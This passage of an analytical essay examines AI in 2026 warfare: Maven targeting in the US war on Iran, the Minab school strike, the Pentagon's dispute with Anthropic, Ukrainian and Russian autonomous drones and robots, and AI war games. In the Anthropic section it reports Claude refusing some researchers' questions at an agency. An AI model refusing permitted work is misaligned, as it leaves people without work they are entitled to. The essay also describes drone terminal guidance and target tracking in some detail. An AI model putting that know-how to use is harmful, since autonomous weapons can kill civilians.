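Cooper, the head of Central Command (Centcom), told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "in less than 40 days, Centcom forces achieved our military objectives," according to the U.S. Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*. (Epic Fury was the American name for the operation.) He said the attacks had degraded the industry behind Iran's drones, missiles and navy by 90%, that the navy would not begin to rebuild for five to ten years, and that Iran could no longer fire hundreds of missiles at once, as it had at Israel. He also said weapons had stopped reaching Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

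O'Connor (2026) reached the opposite verdict in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in Newsweek on 26 November. Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Citing Axios, O'Connor wrote that by July Cooper had told Washington his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Others had reached a similar verdict sooner. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, wrote that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with the help of AI.

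Events since the spring mostly support the second verdict. A ceasefire in June reopened the strait, according to India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), but Trump declared the ceasefire over on 10 July, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). On 4 December the head of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported at least 19 attacks on ships in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and oil prices well over 30% above their pre-war level. A deputy foreign minister sounded more flexible on 6 December. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, he said that Iran could return to a ceasefire and reopen the strait within two days if the blockade ended, and that Washington had not clearly answered the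 offer.

The United States is hurting Iran too. The US Navy has turned back 163 ships under a blockade of Iranian ports, and Central Command said in November that the blockade had kept more than $30 billion of crude oil off the market. The White House says the shipping lanes are open and oil exports from the Gulf have recovered. Trump argues that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Cooper counts Iranian factories, ships and launchers, while O'Connor asks whether Iran has stopped fighting. A country can lose most of its arms industry and still lay mines, which are cheap and easy to hide. One factual dispute remains. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Cooper flatly rejected press reports of intelligence assessments that Iran had kept most of its pre-war missile capacity. Cooper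 and the assessments could both be partly right, since bombing a factory does not destroy missiles already in tunnels, but they can't both be right about the launchers and stockpiles.

The war therefore weakens the claim that fast targeting gives a large edge in war as a whole, because slowness in finding targets was not the main reason the United States could not end the conflict. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This confusion is older than AI. American commanders also ran short of worthwhile targets in Korea and Afghanistan, and faster software mainly makes this happen sooner.

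### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead vary:

| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report* | March | At least 175 |
| Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, citing UN and Iranian officials | March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
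| Klare | May | Over 170 |
| Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| O'Connor | November | 156, including 120 children |

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated the school from the base by 2016 or 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as military. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the New York Times found targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is odd, because imagery of that age should have shown the playground.

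In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

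The Pentagon had also removed people who might have caught the mistake. Hegseth had cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Careful review would not have needed an enormous staff. If a check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a week for ten people working seven hours a day. One person would need more than two months. (The half-hour is an assumption, and a hard case would take longer.)

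It is still unclear how much AI contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. In September, officials involved in the internal inquiry said that some staff had relied too much on Maven. These accounts are compatible, because trusting software to do a check it was never meant to do is a human error. But the Pentagon has not released its report, and no public account establishes whether Claude handled the site, how highly the software ranked it, or whether anyone looked at a recent picture before approving the strike.

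Slower methods have produced the same kind of mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government blamed outdated maps and databases that did not show the embassy had moved, though many Chinese people have never believed this explanation. AI may have made people less likely to question the wrong label on the Minab school, although it did not put the label there. Automation bias includes assuming that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no warning, as the students in Skitka's experiment did.

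Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that looks for signs that a target's file is out of date, and it has already found some outdated files, according to a person familiar with the work. So software could probably have helped prevent the strike if anyone had asked for such a feature beforehand. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely request such features and so don't get them.

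The UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecasts

The war has largely gone as Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. They thought an enemy facing AI would change the problem, attack the data or attack the other side's will to fight, and that wars would be long and their results ambiguous.

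Iran changed the problem by moving the contest to a narrow waterway, where the United States has to persuade shipowners and insurers that their tankers will get through. Maven is good at finding targets, but a longer target list does little to help with that. Iran also put pressure on American politics, because higher oil prices affect voters directly. Both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the elections of 3 November.

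The forecast about data has less support. Americans made the errors in the Minab file, and Iran did not plant them. Reported Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf would fit the forecast if the reports are right, but Maven runs on classified networks, so damage to a commercial data centre would not necessarily slow American targeting.

The war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast, but it is not strong evidence for their theory, because it also fits the simpler view that air power has limits. Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait and would probably have tried it against an air force with no AI. Bombing has often failed to make governments give in, as Arquilla's "yet again" implies.

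Minab is closer to a direct test of whether governments will pay for more judgement when it becomes more valuable, which their economic argument leaves open. The Pentagon bought much faster prediction and cut the staff whose job was to judge the harm to civilians. In their table, the error fits the case where the goal is clear and the data are poor, except that the right data existed but were in the wrong system. This is the sort of organisational failure Lindsay means when he writes in the Georgia Tech article that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

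### The quarrel with Anthropic

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected AI to draw more people into arguments about how to use it. Just before the war, the Pentagon was having such an argument with the company that made Maven's language model.

Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In measures taken on 27 February, the day before the attack, and 3 March, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

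The two courts that heard the case disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the measures before her unlawful and called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The court therefore thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, whether or not the company meant any harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies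 Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The quarrel took up time and effort. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on one supplier and could not easily switch on other models, because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work. The Marine Corps said in March, during the bombing, that it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Michael later said that more than 90% of Anthropic's software had been removed and that the rest would be gone by the end of September. By then Maven had moved to other models, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*.

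There is no sign that any of this slowed the strikes. The heaviest bombing came in the weeks just after the order, while Claude was still in use. So the case supports the forecast of chronic controversy much better than a forecast of slower war. It also bears on how long a lead lasts, because if the Pentagon could replace its language model in about seven months, the model was probably not the hardest part of Maven to copy. A rival might find it harder to match the satellites and the years of work on connecting data.

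### Did fast targeting make the attack more likely?

There is fairly good evidence that AI made the attack faster, even allowing for officials' enthusiasm about the technology. Showing that AI made the attack more likely would require evidence about the decision to go to war, and very little of that is public.

Before the attack, Pentagon officials had the task of finding strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, according to the Los Angeles Times. This plan follows the logic of first-strike advantage, and a tool that can prepare a thousand targets in time makes it look more practical. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, citing The Washington Post, quotes a source who said that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations", which reduced Iran's ability to hit back.

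The model of crisis decisions from the discussion of flash war shows how such confidence could matter. With peace worth 0.5 and the cost of war 0.3, a government that puts its chance of winning after a first strike at 75% expects 0.45 from attacking, so it stays at peace unless it fears an attack. At 85% it expects 0.55 and attacks even if it thinks the enemy will do nothing. If the enemy then closes a vital strait and raises the cost of the war to 0.5, attacking was worth only 0.35. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fast targeting could cause a war even if neither side fears an attack.

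Whether that happened in February 2026 is unknown. The United States and Israel had other reasons to attack, above all Iran's nuclear programme, and had already fought Iran in June 2025. At Minab, the political decision influenced the pace of targeting, because the demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the checks. Minutes of the meetings before the war would be strong evidence if they recorded an adviser arguing that the new software made a quick victory possible, or a president who had earlier refused to attack changing his mind for that reason.

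We can learn even less from the war about pre-emption between equals. Iran had nothing like Maven, and the United States did not fear losing its forces in the first hour. Iran's deterrence rested on missiles, allied militias and the threat to the strait. It failed to prevent the attack, even though the threat to the strait was real.

An incident at sea came closer to the kind of accident that worries scholars of strategic stability. CNN reported in September that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came to light only after American forces had begun moving to force an inspection, and one source said the episode nearly started a war, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. In 1993, without any AI, the United States accused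 another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and inspectors found none. That dispute lasted weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange an inspection in a Saudi port. When AI produces a report in seconds, some of the time saved needs to go to checking it.

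## Ukraine: drones and robots in place of soldiers

In Ukraine, unlike in the war on Iran, both sides have targeting software, and each has had years to learn from the other. Ukraine is also running short of soldiers, which gives it a pressing reason to replace them. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that front-line units often had only 50 to 60% of their intended strength, and some had 30%. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, while small crews ran machines to cover the rest.

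Drones now do most of the damage. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The most common type near the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter that a pilot flies into the target while watching its camera feed. Most FPV drones use no AI. The war is therefore testing remote-controlled machines as replacements for soldiers on a huge scale, but has so far tested software in that role much less.

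### How terminal guidance works

An FPV pilot is most likely to lose control of the drone just before the hit. Portable jammers around a tank or gun drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. The picture can also arrive two or three seconds late, by which time a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about 30 to 40 metres.

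Terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile navigation, hands the end of the flight to a small computer on the drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. An attack with it goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code, without which an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function.
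2. If jamming interrupts the signal on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it.
4. The computer follows the target from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it. Tracking software of this kind typically stores the look of the selected patch of the picture, searches each new frame for the best match, and turns the drone when the match drifts off centre.
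5. The drone finishes the attack by itself. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second locks on to its target from 500 metres away, and a jammer cuts its link to the operator 250 metres from the target. For the last ten seconds, nobody can correct the attack or call it off. A person chose the target but can do nothing if a bus pulls in front of it. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank after losing contact with its operator, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

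Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous. If recognition software selects the target in step 3, the same airframe, camera and computer become an autonomous weapon.

### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and people from Ukrainian and American drone manufacturers. They told her that ordinary FPV missions hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, and drones with terminal guidance 70 to 80% of the time. One or two guided drones could do the work of eight or nine ordinary ones. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but many make or use the product, and interviews are weaker evidence than counts of launches and hits.

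If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, one hit takes 1/p drones on average, so its cost is the price of a drone divided by p. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its guidance module costs from $150 and adds 10 to 20% to a drone's cost, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That implies a drone price of roughly $750 to $1,500. The table uses assumed prices of $1,000 without the module and $1,150 with it.

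| Drone and pilot | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $6,700 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $2,500 |
| Guidance that only doubles the ordinary rate | 30% | 3.3 | $3,800 |
| Guidance at the rate Bondar's interviewees gave | 75% | 1.3 | $1,500 |

The second row uses the midpoint of the 30 to 50% range that Bondar heard for the best pilots. The third uses the low end of The Fourth Law's own claim of a two- to fivefold improvement.

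The saving in drones that the study reports follows from its hit rates, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Nine drones with a 15% hit rate have a 77% chance of at least one hit, almost the same as a single drone with a 75% hit rate. CSIS describes the gain in hit rate as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. A hit also doesn't necessarily destroy the target, because the software usually guides the drone to the tank or trench without finding its weakest point.

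At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to just over 17%. If the interviewees are right, an army should fit one to nearly every drone, and Ukraine seems to have intended to do so. It bought 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production, and Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But reports in September 2026 still suggested that drones with AI functions made up only a small percentage of the millions on both sides, according to Salon.

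Supply may explain part of the gap. Fitting a module to a new type of drone can take weeks, and China has restricted sales of drone parts and electronics to Ukraine. Or the gain in ordinary use may be well below 70 to 80%. The number of drones with guidance is growing. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry was also running trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres. Results from those trials, including misses, would be much better evidence than the interviews.

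### Drones that choose their own targets

In early 2025 Russia reportedly fielded the V2U, a drone that can find, select and attack a target by itself. CSIS's 2025 finding that no weapon in Ukraine could do this is now out of date. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer inside the V2U, and versions they recovered late in 2025 lacked the equipment for communicating with an operator.

In the best-documented attack, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small winged drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to reach a pilot. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, the software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. Investigators could work this out because the Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, and its code listed what its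 makers had trained it to attack. The drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building, killing three people, including a 19-year-old student.

Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians, but Salon's article classed its autonomy as less complete than the V2U's because people had chosen the petrol station. Nobody had selected the propane tanks, so the drone probably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The software's developers had decided in advance which kinds of object were worth destroying, without being able to know who would be standing near the wall.

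Such drones are still unreliable. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in December that Russia was sending AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. He said automatic recognition still made many errors. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects armies to need operators for years, partly because a drone that drifts off course on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten its own side.

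The Ukrainian government says that a human always decides whether to use AI guidance. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that Ukraine's Hornet drones can act autonomously against supply lorries up to 100 kilometres behind the front, but it is unclear whether they pick the lorries themselves. A side that keeps people choosing targets gives up the advantages of a drone with no radio link, which leaves the enemy nothing to jam and doesn't reveal where its operator is.

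### Robots on the ground

Drones have made roughly the last 20 kilometres before the front too dangerous for ordinary lorries, so Ukraine sends small tracked and wheeled robots instead. The robots made 7,511 trips in January 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, more than 22,000 in the first three months of the year. In October they made 31,398, about a thousand a day, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The vast majority were supply runs. The totals come from a scheme that gives units points towards new equipment for each logged mission. This encourages units to log everything, but better record-keeping alone can't explain a fourfold rise.

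Robots have also held and taken positions. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers present. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that the robot was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, which comes to about 22 services in 45 days. Keeping infantry out of the trench may well have saved lives, but the corps still needed a team to operate and service the robot.

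On 14 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The defenders surrendered, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. The Decoder cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In a similar attack without infantry near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered all the ground robots by remote control.

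A larger attempt failed this autumn. Russian channels reported that 28 armed robots had attacked near Lyman, in the east. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were rolling bombs, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones repelled them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

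Ground robots are well behind drones in autonomy because trees, mud and craters are harder to get past than empty sky. In November a Ukrainian regiment said that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator steering it, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it. The same regiment said that robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

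Infantry still have work that robots can't do. Small groups of Russian soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions and hide in buildings, and Kirichenko argues that only soldiers can clear them out and hold the ground. About 36% of the land Russia took in November was land its soldiers had already infiltrated, so infiltration is a large part of how the front moves.

### The people behind each machine

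Bondar and Mande's estimate of three to six people for each small-drone strike applies to one attempt, and most attempts fail. With a crew of four and a 15% hit rate, each hit takes the equivalent of 27 people flying one sortie each. At 75%, it takes about five. That improvement would let an army replace soldiers by getting the same number of hits with a fifth of the crews. But an army that is short of people and has many more targets than it can reach will probably keep its crews and hit five times as many targets.

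Guidance also reduces the skill a pilot needs. Training once required many hours of flying, but soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the software takes over the steering while a person still chooses the target, so more hits depend on that person's judgement.

Other people do work that hardly existed before the war. Volunteers and companies helped the defence ministry label drone footage, often frame by frame, so that software could learn to recognise Russian vehicles. Engineers have to retrain the models as Russian forces change their camouflage. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for aircraft, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of each new type of drone. Long-range strikes need the most preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi drone, which attacks Russian oil refineries, said he usually receives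 a plan of 15 to 20 pages that covers the flight minute by minute. A typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

Software has saved a great deal of labour in offices. Griselda transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian calls, and its founder, who is selling the program, says it cuts the human work by 99%. That claim fits the prediction that automation would go furthest where data are plentiful and the goal is clear.

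Nobody has published a count of the people Ukraine's whole army needs to hold a given length of front, including the robot companies now in almost every brigade. The strongest sign that drones and robots reduce the number of soldiers needed is that half-strength brigades have kept the Russians from breaking through. But Ukraine didn't choose to run its brigades at half strength. Analysts put its shortfall at 300,000 people, and a defence source in Kharkiv told The National that it uses robots because it is "absolutely desperate". Its generals plan to replace 30% of the soldiers in the most dangerous zones with robots and drones, buying 25,000 ground robots this year, which implies that they still expect to need the other 70%.

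### Measure and counter-measure

Both armies jam radio so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. They have found three ways around the jamming. Some drones unroll a hair-thin optical fibre behind them and receive commands through it. Others pass signals from drone to drone in a mesh network, so a jammer has to block many links. A third group uses terminal guidance, in which onboard software takes over from the pilot and steers the drone on its final approach to the target.

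Jamming has no effect on drones guided by fibre-optic cable and little on those that have already locked on to a target, so defenders have gone back to physical obstacles. A photograph in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) shows a Russian drone caught in a net over a road at Druzhkivka, in eastern Ukraine. Nets work however a drone is guided, but they protect only the places where they are hung, and crews have to keep repairing them. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, can cover more ground. Ukraine now exports them to Gulf states that face Iranian attack drones.

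Estimates of how long a lead lasted are rough, because armies hide new weapons and the first sighting often comes well before large-scale use.

| Lead | Who had it | What happened | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drones in large numbers | Russia, from 2024 | Ukraine was making its own in quantity during 2025 | About a year |
| Terminal guidance | Ukraine, from 2024 | Russia had drones with machine vision by about the end of 2024 | Less than a year |
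| Jet-powered attack drones | Russia, from July 2026 | Ukraine went from shooting down 40% to as many as 85% on some days by October | About three months, and only partly over |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Russia, from early 2025 | No confirmed Ukrainian equivalent | More than 18 months, in small numbers |
| Ground robots in large numbers | Ukraine, from 2025 | Russia has thousands as well | Perhaps a year, and not yet over |

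The row on jet drones shows that a working counter-measure can still leave the defender with a problem. UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones* reports that Russia launched 2,800 of them in August, when Ukraine was shooting down about 60%, so about 1,100 were not shot down. In September Russia launched more than 3,500. Ukraine shot down 85% on its best days. At that rate for the whole month, about 525 would have escaped, and at 60%, about 1,400. Yuriy Ignat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that its crews were getting better but did not have more missiles.

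Ukraine says it has hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). By either count, Russia has many of them.

CSIS expected Ukraine to keep its lead in software longer than its lead in hardware, because an enemy could copy a captured drone's parts within weeks, whereas encryption would protect the code. But encryption doesn't hide the fact that such software works, and Russia didn't need to steal the code. It put its own recognition program on an Nvidia computer that is sold to students and start-ups at prices starting from $249.

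Neither army controls the satellites or chips it relies on, so a lead can also depend on outside suppliers. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission, forcing them to rely more on mesh networks.

The third link of the alarming argument, that rivals can't soon copy or counter an edge, therefore looks weak for drones, whose leads have mostly lasted between three months and a year. It looks stronger for software that connects a whole army, such as Ukraine's Delta, for which Russia still has no finished equivalent. Such software is harder to copy than a drone, which soldiers can capture and take apart, because it depends on thousands of units being in the habit of reporting what they see in the same format.

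### A slower war, or a turning one

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, maps the front daily from geolocated videos and photographs. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025) put Russia's gains that year at 4,831 square kilometres, less than 1% of Ukraine. It credited the faster advance partly to new technology, so machines were helping the attacker at that point. Even then, Russian troops moved at a walking pace at best. After more than 118 days inside Pokrovsk, a town of about 30 square kilometres, they held two-thirds of it, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025).

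Russia's advance has almost stopped in 2026. Russia has gained about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, according to an analysis of ISW's data in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. In September and October it lost slightly more territory than it gained. By November, ISW judged that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

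Counts for November differ even on which side gained territory. ISW found a net Russian gain of 19.89 square kilometres, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). Russian troops seized or consolidated 196.51 square kilometres, and Ukraine freed or cleared 214.21. The difference between these two figures doesn't match the net figure, probably because ISW counts infiltrated land separately. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reported that Ukraine had regained 88 square kilometres and that November was Russia's fourth month of net losses in 2026. The gap between the counts is small for a front more than 1,000 kilometres long.

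At the end of November, the heaviest fighting was in the Donetsk region. Russia has been trying to take Kostiantynivka for over a year, and Ukrainian forces still hold positions in the north of the city, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*. Near Dobropillia, the Russians cut their daily attacks from about 30 in October to 17 and failed to reach the road to Kramatorsk. Russia still occupies about 19% of Ukraine, including Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that its proxies held before 2022.

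On one reading of these events, machines strengthen the defence and prolong the war. Small crews can see and hit almost anything that moves near the front, so neither army can gather enough vehicles for a breakthrough. This resembles the long, ambiguous conflict that Goldfarb and Lindsay forecast. Jomini of the West (2026) takes a similar view of the battlefield in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judging Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas very likely spent but noting that Ukraine gained nothing in the last week of November.

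More hopefully, machines may allow the smaller army to attack. By May Ukraine had taken back up to 600 square kilometres this year with the help of ground robots and drones, according to The National. Zelensky puts the gains from a single operation around Oleksandrivka, in the south-east, at 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026).

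These gains matter to the people who live there, but 875 square kilometres is less than 1% of the land Russia holds, which is about 115,000 square kilometres, or 19% of Ukraine. At 80 square kilometres a month, and with no Russian gains elsewhere, Ukraine would need more than a century to recover the rest. Fronts don't always move at a steady rate, as the German army's collapse in 1918 showed after years of near-stalemate, and an army can break when it runs out of willing soldiers. For now the figures fit the first reading better, though the thicker defence has helped Ukraine more than Russia this year.

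Losses may determine which interpretation proves correct. By Ukraine's count, 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in November, more than in any other month of the war and about 350 for each square kilometre Russia seized. Fedorov had said in February that further advance would become impossible above 200 per square kilometre, so either his threshold was too low or Ukraine's count is too high. Russia also has other options, and is putting more effort into long-range strikes on cities, which robots in trenches cannot stop.

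It is hard to say how much of the change is due to AI. Most drones had human pilots throughout, Russia lost its Starlink access in February, and Russian troops were dying faster than before. The fairest comparison would be between similar brigades with and without guided drones. Ukraine's armed forces could make this comparison from their own records but have not published one.

The war has also affected what a government can expect from attacking first, in two opposite ways. On land, cheap drones have made a surprise invasion look less promising, because a defender with enough of them can inflict heavy losses for every kilometre the attacker advances. In the crisis model, that lowers f, the attacker's chance of winning after striking first. But the defender has to have the drones ready when the invasion starts. Russia took far more land in the first month of its 2022 invasion, before either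 side had many drones, than it has in all the years since.

Valuable equipment parked in the open, however, is vulnerable to surprise attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at airfields, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials put the number nearer 20. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons. A government that fears such an attack in a crisis has a reason to use its aircraft before it loses them, unless it has built shelters for them or scattered them.

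## War games and simulated crises with AI

Much of the evidence about machines and escalation comes from war games, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and umpires or a computer work out the consequences of their choices. In recent years, researchers have also run games with AI models as the players.

### The RAND game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, describes the best-known game of this kind. It was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to hold back China, the strongest power in East Asia, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Human players could move forces, choose how much autonomy to give them, and attack. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020)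 that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

Junichi Fukuda retold the main moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank:

1. American hackers cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI advisory system. The carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China simply watched.
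3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations against Japanese shipping and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
5. American and Japanese forces went after the submarines. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first deaths of the game.
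6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account gives that conclusion little support, because slower machines could have made every one of these moves. The conflict grew because the Americans misread the one-ship blockade, China thought it could destroy unmanned craft at little risk, and a crew then died. Wong had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring, but she said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

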